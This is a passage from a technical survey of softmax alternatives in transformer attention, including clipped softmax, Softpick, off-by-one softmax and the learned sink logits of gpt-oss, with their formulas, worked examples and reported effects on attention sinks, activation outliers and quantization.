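The zero threshold is a better guide. With γ = −0.025, the threshold is 0.024 at every text length. This is about three times the average weight at 128 tokens but less than the average weight at 32, so a head can output exactly zero only if the text has at least 41 tokens. On a 32-token text, a head that learned to output zero by attending evenly would keep 22.5% of its weight.

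The researchers also measured how often each model filled in masked words correctly at different lengths. The last column shows normalised clipped softmax, their proposed correction.

| Tokens | Standard | Clipped | Normalised clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 59.4% | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| 48 | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| 64 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 96 | 67.2% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 128 | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

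The clipped model is better at 96 and 128 tokens and clearly worse at 32, where its heads can no longer output zero.

### Normalised clipped softmax

The correction fixes the unclipped total instead of γ. The engineer chooses ζ and a constant β, and requires

$$\zeta + (T-1)\gamma = \beta$$

Solving for γ gives a value that depends on the length of the current text:

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta - \zeta}{T - 1}$$

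The rest of the function is unchanged. For BERT, Liao and Monz set ζ = 1 and β = −2.175, so γ is still −0.025 at 128 tokens but becomes −0.102 at 32. This keeps the zero threshold at about three times the average weight. Together with the earlier condition for a zero output, the formula implies that a head can output exactly zero only if β is zero or negative, in which case it can do so at any length above one token.

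Both versions use the same γ at the pretraining length, so the fine-tuning results mostly isolate the effect of the length correction. The correction raised the STS-B score from 41.8 to 68.5 and the GLUE average from 68.2 to 73.8. The GLUE gain recovered only 5.6 of the 13.5 points lost, so something besides length must contribute to the loss. One possible cause, which the researchers did not test, is that clipped weights receive no direct gradient, so fine-tuning may not easily raise attention weights that became zero during pretraining.

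Liao and Monz also argue that normalisation makes the quantized model less sensitive to the pretraining length. When they trained a smaller BERT on 256-token sequences, the 8-bit perplexity was 6.45 with normalisation and 9.28 without. But their stated settings give almost identical γ values, −0.01245 with normalisation and −0.0125 without, so variation between training runs is a likelier explanation for the difference.

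Clipping also helped less in BERT-large, which has 335 million parameters. Quantization raised perplexity only from 4.84 to 5.54 with standard softmax, and from 4.59 to 4.78 with clipped softmax. The standard model's largest activations were much smaller than in BERT-base, perhaps because the researchers trained BERT-large at a seventh of BERT-base's learning rate.

### Mixed results in causal models

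For the causal model OPT-125M, Liao and Monz set *T* to the position of the current token and changed β to 0.9. At position *n*, γ is then −0.1/(*n* − 1), and the weights always add up to at least 0.9, so no head can output zero. This clipping is far milder than the α = 12 setting that had failed on OPT.

The normalised version had a perplexity of 15.86, almost the same as the standard model's 15.84, and it lowered 8-bit perplexity from 21.18 to 18.33. The maximum infinity norm fell only from 340 to 241. The new version changed both the strength of the clip and its dependence on position, so it is unclear from this test which change made the difference. The simple gate from the original paper had done better, with an 8-bit perplexity of 16.25. In OPT-350M, the normalised version was much worse after quantization than standard softmax, and the researchers concluded that it suits BERT-like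 models and small causal models.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, report better results for ordinary clipped softmax in three larger causal models. They took published models, converted them to a design in which each layer reads a softmax-weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and continued training. Each cell below gives the value for standard softmax, then for clipped softmax.

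| Model | Kurtosis | Maximum infinity norm | Perplexity | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 91.7 → 3.3 | 84.4 → 14.2 | 8.98 → 9.05 | 30.2 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 93.0 → 3.0 | 74.8 → 14.2 | 10.57 → 10.37 | 36.6 → 21.4 |
| Phi-4 | 38.8 → 4.8 | 38.0 → 24.5 | 11.21 → 11.43 | 1,177 → 23.1 |

Clipping can therefore reduce outliers in a causal model with little effect on perplexity. However, Luo and colleagues found a kurtosis of only about 3 and an infinity norm below 5 in the original LLaMA model. The conversion created most of the outliers that clipping removed, so the result may not carry over to standard transformers.

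### Clipping as a guard against divergence

Training can also diverge, meaning that the loss rises sharply and does not recover. One cause is growing attention logits, which push the softmax towards putting all its weight on one token. In *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (2024), Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues at Nvidia tested whether clipped softmax prevents divergence, since clipped weights pass back no direct gradient. They trained an 830-million-parameter causal model on 4,096-token sequences, using ζ = 1.03 and γ = −0.03, and raised the learning rate until training failed.

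The standard model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With clipped softmax, the model did not diverge at 0.008 but did at 0.02, the next rate tested. Halving the logits before an ordinary softmax worked equally well. Normalising the queries and keys worked much better, preventing divergence at 0.04.

The clip was also very strong for such long sequences. At 4,096 tokens, a γ of −0.03 corresponds to an α of about 123, compared with the 2 to 4 that worked best in BERT. Rybakov and colleagues report no perplexity or outlier measurements for clipped softmax, so their test shows only a small gain in stability.

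### Softpick: a threshold on the logit

Clipped softmax compares each token's weight with a threshold. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, instead set the threshold on the attention logit itself. Their function gives token *i* the weight

$$\text{softpick}(s)_i = \frac{\max(e^{s_i} - 1,\; 0)}{\sum_j |e^{s_j} - 1|}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every token with a logit *s* of zero or below gets a weight of exactly zero, because *e*<sup>s</sup> − 1 is then zero or negative.

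For logits of 2, 1 and −10, the values of *e*<sup>s</sup> − 1 are 6.39, 1.72 and about −1. The denominator is 9.11, so the weights are 0.70, 0.19 and 0, which add up to 0.89. If all three logits are −10, all three weights are zero. Unlike clipped softmax, Softpick needs no stretch factors and lets a head output nothing even at the first token.

Negative logits have no effect on the numerator, but because of the absolute value they still change the denominator, so they receive a gradient if at least one other logit is positive. If every logit is negative, the head outputs zero and gets no gradient from that token.

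Zuhri and colleagues trained models from scratch at two sizes, 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens. In the table, a head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| | 340M, softmax | 340M, Softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, Softpick |
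|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (per word) | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Kurtosis | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |

Softpick removed the sinks in both the 340-million-parameter and 1.8-billion-parameter models and cut kurtosis by a factor of at least 30. Its training loss was only 0.004 higher than softmax's in the smaller model, but 0.12 higher in the larger one.

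The smaller outliers helped only at low precision. At 340 million parameters, perplexity after 3-bit GPTQ quantization was 31.5 for Softpick and 34.6 for softmax. At 1.8 billion parameters, softmax still had the lower perplexity at 3 bits, 19.2 against 21.8 for Softpick, and both models became unusable at 2 bits, though Softpick was less bad.

Zuhri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result at the larger size. The first, which they call underscoring, is that each irrelevant token can add as much as 1 to the denominator. If one relevant token has a logit of 5 and all the others have strongly negative logits, the relevant token's weight is about 0.60 among 100 irrelevant tokens and about 0.04 among 4,000.

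Some heads also stop working. The researchers counted a head as dead if its output was practically zero for at least 95% of tokens. Dead heads were most common early in training, but at the end they still made up 9% of heads in the small model and 21% in the large one. Forcing these heads to output zero everywhere raised the small model's perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4, so their output on a few tokens was important. In the large model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, which suggests that most of its dead heads were wasted.

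### Why the negative logits have to stay in the denominator

Underscoring would disappear if negative logits did not count in the denominator. Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) tried this in *Underscoring the Problem* and found that the model did not learn. Softpick itself trained normally, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why Softpick Fails at Initialization". The failures occurred in variants that dropped or shrank the negative part.

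In an untrained model, a logit is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If a token can read *t* tokens, all its logits are therefore negative with probability roughly 2<sup>−t</sup>, which is one half for the first token and a quarter for the second. A token with only negative logits gets no output and no gradient from the head. The gradient is a more serious problem when a single logit is just above zero. Without the negative part, the weight for that logit jumps from 0 to almost 1 as the logit crosses zero, so the gradient there is very large.

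Sood and colleagues measured gradient norms above 10<sup>12</sup> in a 130-million-parameter model, and its loss stayed at the level of random guessing. Training still broke down within 1,000 steps when they kept 11% or 30% of the negative part. However, when they gradually reduced the negative part to 11% in a trained 340-million-parameter Softpick model, the model could still find a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler text 97% of the time, though it failed completely at zero. The negative part seems to matter most early in training, although some of it must remain.

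They also tried keeping the full denominator in the output but ignoring its negative part when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, this variant found the hidden number every time in texts of about 1,000 tokens, while Softpick never did. At 130 million, Softpick found it 99.8% of the time and the variant 85.6%. Only one model was trained per setting, so chance may explain the reversal. None of these runs is large enough to show why Softpick fell behind at 1.8 billion parameters.

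### Rectified softmax at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

The largest from-scratch test of a function close to clipped softmax appeared under Softpick's name. At Tencent, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 20 versions of a causal transformer, including the standard one, with the same data and training settings. They give the formula for Softpick as

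$$\max\left(p - \frac{1}{n},\; 0\right)$$

where *p* is the ordinary softmax weight and *n* the number of keys. An appendix confirms that they ran this function and did not rescale the weights afterwards. It describes the function as a variant from the Softpick paper, but the rectified variants that Zuhri and colleagues describe have weights that add up to one whenever any logit is positive, and these do not.

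Clipped softmax with ζ = 1 and α = 1 is almost the same function:

$$\max\left(\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)p - \frac{1}{n},\; 0\right)$$

Clipped softmax and the Tencent function differ by at most *p*/*n*, or less than 0.001 with 1,024 keys. They differ most at the first token, whose only weight is 1. Clipped softmax leaves that weight at 1, while the Tencent function reduces it to 0 if *n* counts only the tokens that the query can see. The paper describes the removed weights as "below-uniform", which suggests that *n* is counted this way.

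Zhao and colleagues trained each version on 23 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over 12 tasks. They trained the standard model and the rectified softmax model three times each, with different random seeds, to measure how much scores vary by chance.

| 1.2B model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.4820 | 0.4815 | 0.4853 | 0.4829 |
| Rectified softmax | 0.4922 | 0.4905 | 0.4931 | 0.4919 |

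The gain of 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points, is small but more than four times the standard deviation across the standard runs. The worst rectified run beat the best standard run. Only one other modification remained significant after the study's correction for testing many changes.

At 3 billion parameters, the rectified softmax scored 0.5084 and the standard model 0.4989, a gain of 0.0095 with one seed each. All seven promising modifications that finished training at this size beat the standard model, by 0.009 to 0.017, and the rectified softmax ranked sixth. An unusually poor standard run could therefore explain part of every gain.

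These results show that removing below-average weights can leave a causal model unharmed in full precision, and may improve it slightly. Zhao and colleagues did not test the stronger clipping that removed BERT's outliers, nor did they measure sinks, outliers or accuracy after quantization. In the earlier OPT-125M tests, α = 1 worsened kurtosis and 8-bit perplexity but barely changed full-precision perplexity.

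The study also shows that perplexity alone is a poor guide to task performance. Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the task average by 16 percentage points. BERT's fine-tuning scores had shown a similar mismatch.

Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, did measure the sink for the same function, with *n* set to the token's position. They trained on 10 billion tokens in 512-token sequences. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 5.46% to 0.54%, and heads discarded more than half of their total attention. Validation loss rose from 2.62 to 2.67, while the average task score stayed almost the same (45.40 against 45.48).

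Fu and colleagues also let each head learn how much to subtract. When the subtraction started at 1/*n*, the first token's share fell to 0.18% and the loss was 2.64. When it started at zero, the share was still 4.15% at the end of training. They suggest that the model comes to rely on a sink early in training, which makes the sink hard to remove later.

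## Off-by-one softmax: Miller's proposal and the first attempts to test it

In July 2023, Evan Miller proposed the off-by-one softmax, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can shrink all its weights together. The weights stay above zero, whereas clipped softmax and Softpick let a head output nothing by setting small weights to exactly zero. Miller ran no experiments but predicted that the change would remove outliers and make models easier to quantize. The first small tests did not settle whether it does. In a more careful comparison that autumn, a model with the off-by-one softmax reached normal perplexity but still depended on the first few tokens of its text.

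### The formula and the phantom key

The off-by-one softmax gives token *i* the weight

$$\text{softmax}_1(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s* are the attention logits. Since *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1, the extra term is exactly what one more token with a logit of 0 would add to an ordinary softmax. This imaginary token is the phantom key. Its key vector is zero, so its dot product with any query is 0, and its value vector is also zero, so the attention it receives adds nothing to the output. Xiao and colleagues point out this equivalence, as does *ReLIC* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning for simulated robots.

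The phantom mass, the share of attention that goes to the phantom key, is 1 divided by the same denominator. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 11.11, so the denominator is 12.11. The tokens get weights of 0.610, 0.224 and 0.083. The phantom key gets the remaining 0.083, the same as the third token, because both have a logit of 0.

If all three logits are −10, ordinary softmax still gives each token a third of the attention. Off-by-one softmax gives each token 0.0045% and the phantom key more than 99.98%.

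### A gate controlled by the logits

Let *Z* be the sum of the exponentials, and let the phantom key have a logit *b*, so that it adds *e*<sup>b</sup> to the denominator. Each weight then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^b + Z} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{e^b + Z}$$

The left factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The right factor is the same for every token, and dividing its top and bottom by *Z* turns it into a sigmoid:

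$$\frac{Z}{e^b + Z} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - \ln Z}} = \sigma(\ln Z - b)$$

The head's output is therefore the ordinary attention output multiplied by one number between 0 and 1:

$$o = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_j e^{s_j} - b\Big)\; o_{\text{softmax}}$$

In Miller's version, *b* is 0. The log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, is a smooth version of the maximum. It is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of tokens.

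Off-by-one softmax reduces the total weight but keeps the ratios between tokens, so a token with twice the weight of another under ordinary softmax still has twice the weight. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) criticise the phantom key because it leaves the relative allocation among tokens largely unchanged and because its term in the denominator does not depend on the input. The total does vary between queries, but only through the logits. The gate that Bondarenko and colleagues tested computes its score separately, from the token's input vector.

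A head can still adjust the total without changing the relative weights, by adding the same amount to all its logits. For example, some transformers add a learned constant vector to every key, which changes all of a query's logits equally. This vector has no effect with ordinary softmax, but with a phantom key, whose own logit stays at 0, it can make the whole head's output stronger or weaker for a given query.

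### Why the effect depends on context length

When a head attends to 1,024 real tokens and all their logits are 0, the phantom key gets 1/1,025 of the attention, or about 0.1%. For the phantom key to get 99%, every real token's logit must fall to about −11.5. The table gives the same figures for other lengths, assuming that all real tokens have the same logit.

| Tokens the head reads | Phantom mass with all logits at 0 | Logit needed to discard 50% | Logit needed to discard 99% |
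|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −4.6 |
| 16 | 5.9% | −2.8 | −7.4 |
| 128 | 0.78% | −4.9 | −9.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.098% | −6.9 | −11.5 |
| 32,768 | 0.003% | −10.4 | −15.0 |

In a causal model, the off-by-one softmax can reduce the first token's weight on itself almost to zero, while ordinary and clipped softmax fix it at 1. Later tokens have more logits, so the added 1 in the denominator matters less unless training lowers those logits.

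A head that outputs almost nothing on short texts can therefore output much more on long ones. If it learns to give every irrelevant token a logit of −9.4, its attention weights over 128 such tokens sum to 1%. The sum rises to about 7.5% over 1,024 tokens and about 72% over 32,768. Clipped softmax with a fixed γ has the opposite problem, since its heads can output exactly zero on long texts but not on short ones.

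A head that outputs almost nothing for one query can still be fully active for the next, because a strong match easily outweighs the phantom key. If 1,023 tokens have logits of −11.5 and one has a logit of 5, the tokens together receive 99.3% of the attention weight, nearly all of it on the matching one.

The attention weights never reach exactly zero, because every exponential is positive. Once their sum is small, lowering all logits by another 2.3 cuts it by a factor of ten. The gradient shrinks too but does not disappear, so a head whose weights have wrongly become small can recover, though slowly. By contrast, an all-zero row under clipped softmax or Softpick passes back no gradient.

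### The usual implementation mistake

Software cannot safely compute the formula as written, because the exponential of a large logit can exceed the largest number the computer's format can hold. Programmers avoid this in ordinary softmax by subtracting the largest logit, *m*, from every logit first. The subtraction cancels out and leaves the weights unchanged. In the off-by-one softmax, the 1 needs the same rescaling:

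$$\frac{e^{s_i - m}}{e^{-m} + \sum_j e^{s_j - m}}$$

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by *e*<sup>−m</sup> gives this version, as explained in the documentation of *quietGPT*, an early software project for testing Miller's idea.

The usual mistake is to subtract *m* from the logits but still add a plain 1, as the code in *Quiet Attention* (kyegomez, 2023) does. The phantom key's logit then always equals the largest real logit. The table compares the total weight on three real tokens under the correct and mistaken formulas.

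| Logits of the three tokens | Correct total | Total if the 1 is not rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.500 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.917 | 0.601 |
| −10, −10, −10 | 0.00014 | 0.750 |

An experiment whose code contains this mistake would not test Miller's proposal, because a head could never discard more than half of its attention and would discard the most when it had found one clear match. The output would also depend only on the differences between logits, as in ordinary softmax, so lowering them all by the same amount would have no effect.

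The correct formula can overflow when all logits are strongly negative, because *e*<sup>−m</sup> is then very large. Half precision, a 16-bit format, overflows above 65,504, which *e*<sup>−m</sup> exceeds when *m* falls below about −11.1. A head needs logits of −11.5 to discard 99% of its attention over 1,024 tokens, which is low enough to cause the overflow. Including the phantom key's 0 when choosing the maximum avoids the problem, because no exponent is then positive.

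A programmer can also leave the softmax alone and add an extra position with a zero key and a zero value. The machine-learning library PyTorch already had an option for this, `add_zero_attn`. Weights & Biases' *Training Tiny Llamas for Fun—and Science* derives the off-by-one formula from the code for that option. Google's Flaxformer library also had a softmax with an extra logit of zero, which its documentation described as a way to attend to nothing.

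*Flash-Attention-Softmax-N*, a software package written after Miller's post, replaces the 1 with any constant *n*. This is the same as giving the phantom key a logit of ln *n*.

### Miller's argument and prediction

In the post *Attention Is Off By One*, Miller contrasts two uses of softmax. At the end of a language model, softmax gives probabilities for the next token, which should sum to one because some token has to come next. Inside an attention head, the output is an optional addition to the residual stream, but Miller complains that softmax "forces each attention head to make an annotation", even if it has nothing to add.

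Miller proposed changing the softmax inside attention but not the one at the model's output. He had considered calling the new function "ghostmax", after its extra zero-valued entry. As all logits fall towards minus infinity, the new function's weights go to zero, whereas ordinary softmax weights still sum to one. kyegomez calls this an "escape hatch" for a head that should output nothing. When at least one logit is well above zero, the function behaves almost like ordinary softmax.

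Miller built on the finding by Bondarenko and colleagues that outliers occur mostly at separators and punctuation, where idle heads put their attention. Miller predicted that if heads could output nothing without attending to such tokens, the outliers would not develop. According to *Flash-Attention-Softmax-N*, the prediction covered outliers in both activations and weights. Miller was "99.44% sure" that the change would break the feedback loop behind the outliers and make quantization much easier. The post reported no training runs and asked readers to try the change.

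The algebra supports this prediction only in part. To leave 127 other tokens 1% of the attention, a phantom key needs the same lead of about 9.4 in its logit as an ordinary sink, and an exact zero would still take an infinite one. If the head keeps a share *t* of its attention, raising all logits by a small amount changes *t* at the rate

$$t(1 - t)$$

which is never exactly zero. Training can therefore keep pushing the logits down for as long as a quieter head lowers the loss.

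The phantom key does change how the model can produce the gap. An ordinary sink is a real token, which the model has to mark with large values according to the four-step hypothesis. A phantom key has the same logit in every text, so instead of marking a token, the model can give all real keys a shared component and point the query away from it. The gated OPT models suggest that this could be enough to reduce outliers, since their outliers shrank greatly even though their gates never reached exactly zero either.

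### Objections and replies

Some machine-learning practitioners who discussed the post online doubted that heads needed the change. One argued that a head can already produce a small output by spreading its attention evenly, because value vectors pointing in unrelated directions largely cancel. The average of 1,024 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.03. Others replied that it is hard for a network to make so many logits equal, and that the method fails on short texts, since the average of two such vectors has a length of 0.71. It also fails if the value vectors share a direction. Trained models mostly use sinks, which suggests that spreading attention evenly is not an easy substitute.

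The same critic suggested that the value matrix or the later feed-forward network could suppress an unwanted output. But a token has only one value vector per head, and every query that reads the token receives the same one. If that vector is zero, the token cannot pass information to any query through that head. The feed-forward network reads the residual stream only after the model has added the attention output to it, so it would have to compute what the head had added and subtract it.

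A more serious objection was that adding 1 makes no practical difference in long texts, because 2,000 logits near zero already give a denominator of about 2,000. This is true of an untrained model, but training can lower the logits once doing so helps. The critic answered that weight decay prevents this. If it keeps queries and keys at a length of 1, no dot product can fall below −1, and the 2,000 exponentials still add up to at least about 736.

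That bound is too strict, because weight decay does not hold queries and keys to a length of 1. In a head with 64 coordinates, a logit of −11.5 requires a dot product of −92. Two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions reach this if each has a length of 9.6, or about 1.2 per coordinate, which is not extreme. All the keys must also share the direction that the query points away from, which is harder to achieve.

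Several people, citing the PyTorch option and their own unpublished trials, said the idea was old and had never helped much. One had added a learned sink to each head and found that the training loss changed by no more than the usual variation between runs, perhaps because a token can already attend to itself when it needs nothing else. Defenders replied that loss is the wrong measure for a claim about outliers, and that people who had tried the trick earlier had probably not looked at outliers. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that the claim was still untested.

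People also disagreed about whether a small model could test the proposal. Bondarenko and colleagues had already measured large outliers in BERT and OPT models with little more than 100 million parameters, but some people thought that outliers appear only in models with billions of parameters, which would have made the experiment impractical for most readers.

### Small tests by enthusiasts

The project *quietGPT* set out to train nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, with each of the two functions and compare the kurtosis of each layer's weights. Its documentation gives worked examples of the function but no kurtosis values or conclusion, and lists perplexity and the kurtosis of the activations as still to do. The activations matter more here because the outliers described by Bondarenko and colleagues occur in them, and a model with unremarkable weights can still produce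 extreme activations.

Another project, *nanoGPT @ softmax1*, described its experiment in advance so its author would not be tempted to adjust it later. The plan was to train a six-layer model on Reddit text in 256-token sequences, then measure the kurtosis of the weights. The author expected perplexity not to change and planned to record it without using it to judge the result. The project's description contains no results either.

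Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, trained small versions of Meta's Llama architecture with off-by-one softmax on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. It measured the largest absolute value and the kurtosis of the outputs of the attention layers and the feed-forward networks. Neither measure differed significantly from the standard model's, and the company drew no firm conclusion.

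The larger of its two models, with 110 million parameters, diverged quickly when the added constant was 1, so the company reduced it to 0.001. This gives the phantom key a logit of −6.9 instead of 0. With 1,024 tokens at a logit of 0, the phantom key then receives about one millionth of the attention, and a head would have to lower every token's logit to −18.4 to discard 99% of its attention. The result for this model is therefore very weak evidence about Miller's version. The divergence is also only weak evidence against the constant 1, since Xiao and colleagues trained a larger model with it and reached normal perplexity.

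### A comparison with a learnable sink token

Xiao and colleagues wanted models that could process an endless stream of text while keeping only some tokens in memory. Existing models needed to keep about four initial tokens to do this. The researchers suspected that training had turned several ordinary tokens into sinks because the models had no dedicated sink, so they tested two ways of providing one.

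They trained three language models with 160 million parameters from scratch under identical settings. The first used ordinary softmax. The second used off-by-one softmax, which they call "zero sink" because it is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. The third used ordinary softmax but began every training sample with an extra token whose vector the model learned. They followed the training recipe of Pythia, a family of open research models, but with a smaller batch size, and trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a large public text collection.

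The table shows perplexity on a book when the model can read only 1,024 tokens at a time. The columns differ in how many of those 1,024 tokens come from the start of the text. For the model with a learnable sink token, that token counts as the first.

| Model | No initial tokens | 1 initial token | 2 initial tokens | 4 initial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
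| Off-by-one softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

With four initial tokens in memory, all three models perform equally well, so the off-by-one softmax did no visible harm to perplexity. Without them, the off-by-one model fails completely, even though its phantom key is still present as part of the formula. The model must therefore have learned to rely on its first tokens as well.

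Xiao and colleagues' results hardly support even their limited conclusion that the zero sink reduces the problem "to some extent". The off-by-one model does worse than the ordinary one with zero, one or two initial tokens, and better by only 0.04 with four.

However, the rise in perplexity without the initial tokens is a poor measure of how strong a sink is. Among published models with ordinary softmax, perplexity without those tokens was 17.90 for Falcon-7B and 3,360 for Llama-2-7B, but keeping four of them brings both models to about 12 or less. The 160-million-parameter comparison also has only one model of each kind, so much of the gap between 27.87 and 29,214 may be due to chance. Still, a perplexity of 29,214 shows that the off-by-one model needed its first tokens.

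The learnable sink token worked much better for streaming. Keeping that token alone worked as well as keeping it with other initial tokens. The model trained with it also scored about as well as the ordinary model on seven standard benchmarks. The token does not remove the sink, though. Attention maps show heads in every layer concentrating on the learnable token, with less attention on the other initial tokens. Xiao and colleagues recommended training future models with such a token.

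A learnable token's key produces a different logit for each query, while a phantom key's logit is always 0. The token's value vector can also be nonzero. This could matter because Sun and colleagues found that idle heads in LLaMA2-7B add a nearly fixed vector, which a phantom key's zero value cannot supply. *ReLIC* combines the two approaches by giving each attention layer a learned key and value, which reproduce the off-by-one softmax when both are zero.

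The start of training may also explain the result. With 1,024 tokens, the phantom key and the first token each receive about a thousandth of an untrained model's attention, so neither has an advantage. The model can favour the first token by raising one logit, but it can favour the phantom key only by lowering the logits of all the real tokens. If an ordinary sink forms first, training may do little to remove it, which would match what Fu and colleagues saw when their learned subtraction started at zero.

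Xiao and colleagues did not report attention weights for the off-by-one model, so their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also did not measure the model's outliers or quantize it, so they did not test Miller's main prediction. A later controlled study, *From Attention to Activation*, found that off-by-one softmax nearly eliminated the sink, so a model that uses it need not rely on the first token.

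## Learned sink logits for each head, as in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the constant 1 in the denominator of the off-by-one softmax with the exponential of a sink logit that each head learns. This adds one parameter per head and lets some heads output almost nothing more readily than others. In gpt-oss-20b, heads discard between a third and a half of their attention on average, but several layers still attend heavily to the first token. Xiaomi and DeepSeek have since adopted the same formula. Xiaomi found that it helped a model in which most layers attend only to a short window of text, while MiniMax saw no consistent benefit and left it out.

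### One learned threshold per head

In head *h*, with sink logit *b*<sub>h</sub>, token *i* gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s* are the attention logits. The phantom key works as before, except that its logit is now *b*<sub>h</sub> instead of 0. With *b*<sub>h</sub> = 0 the formula is the off-by-one softmax, and as *b*<sub>h</sub> falls towards minus infinity it becomes ordinary softmax.

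The sigmoid identity from the previous section gives the phantom mass π directly:

$$\pi = \sigma\Big(b_h - \ln \sum_j e^{s_j}\Big)$$

A head discards half of its attention when the log-sum-exp of its logits equals *b*<sub>h</sub>, and more than half when the log-sum-exp is lower. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) therefore describes the sink logit as a learned threshold. A head whose logits are below it adds less to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink logit as an implicit gate on each head.

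The phantom mass varies with how well each query matches the tokens, even though the threshold is fixed. Suppose a head with *b*<sub>h</sub> = 4.1 attends to 1,024 tokens. If all their logits are −7.4, the phantom key gets 99% of the attention. If the next query matches one of the tokens with a logit of 8, the phantom mass drops to 2%. A higher threshold also weakens moderate matches. If the matching token's logit is 5, the phantom key still gets 29%, compared with 0.7% if *b*<sub>h</sub> were 0.

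Raising *b*<sub>h</sub> by 4.1 has the same effect on the weights as lowering every real logit by 4.1. The sink logit supplies this offset directly, whereas in the off-by-one softmax a head has to produce it through its queries and keys, which also have to encode which tokens the head attends to.

The table shows how much this helps at different lengths. Each cell gives the phantom mass when all real logits are 0 and, in brackets, the logit that every real token must have for the head to discard 99% of its attention. The values 1.1 and 4.1 are the lowest and highest layer averages for gpt-oss-20b in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026).

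| Tokens the head reads | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1.1 | *b* = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.78% (−9.4) | 2.3% (−8.3) | 32% (−5.3) |
| 1,024 | 0.098% (−11.5) | 0.29% (−10.4) | 5.6% (−7.4) |
| 131,072 | 0.0008% (−16.4) | 0.002% (−15.3) | 0.05% (−12.3) |

A learned threshold doesn't remove the dependence on sequence length. If a head with *b* = 4.1 has learned to output almost nothing over 128 tokens by giving each a logit of −5.3, it would discard only about 92% of its attention over 1,024 such tokens.

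Training adjusts *b*<sub>h</sub> by gradient descent, like any other parameter. If *o* is the head's output for one query, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial b_h} = -\pi\, o$$

Raising the sink logit therefore shrinks each output in proportion to its phantom mass. All queries in a head share the same sink logit, so its gradient sums this effect over the training text, and *b*<sub>h</sub> rises if smaller outputs lower the loss on balance. Queries with intermediate phantom mass have the most influence, because a small change in *b*<sub>h</sub> hardly alters the output when the phantom mass is near 0, and there is almost no output left to change when it is near 1.

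### The gpt-oss models and their 128-token windows

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likens the learned term in the softmax denominator to off-by-one attention and attention sinks. According to the card, this term "enables the attention mechanism to pay no attention to any tokens". The card's architecture description does not compare the learned term with ordinary softmax.

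Each attention layer in gpt-oss has 64 query heads, each with its own sink logit. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, has 24 layers and therefore 1,536 sink logits, while the larger, with 116.8 billion, has 36 layers and 2,304. Each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values, a common way to save memory. Because the heads in a group still have separate sink logits, they can differ in how strong a match between query and key it takes to draw attention away from the sink.

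The layers alternate between full attention, in which each token can attend to the whole preceding text, up to 131,072 tokens, and windowed attention, in which it can attend to only the latest 128 tokens. Windowed attention requires much less computation on long texts.

The windowed layers most need a way to output nothing, because the first token soon leaves the window. In a text of 1,024 tokens, 896 positions (87.5%) cannot attend to it. A head at those positions would have to use another token as its sink, and every token leaves the window after 128 positions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, identifies the same weakness in simple windowed layers, which cannot absorb unused attention when the window contains nothing useful.

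Xiao and colleagues' test of Llama-2-13B showed how badly a model trained with full attention can fail once the first tokens drop out of its window. MIT Han Lab explains that dropping these tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator, so the remaining tokens receive much more weight. This failure probably overstates the problem for a model trained with windows from the start, which can adapt to them. A sink logit avoids the problem altogether because it belongs to the head, not to a position in the text. *Heads of Security* (2026), a study of defences for gpt-oss against malicious instructions hidden in its input, points out that the sink remains available whatever the window contains.

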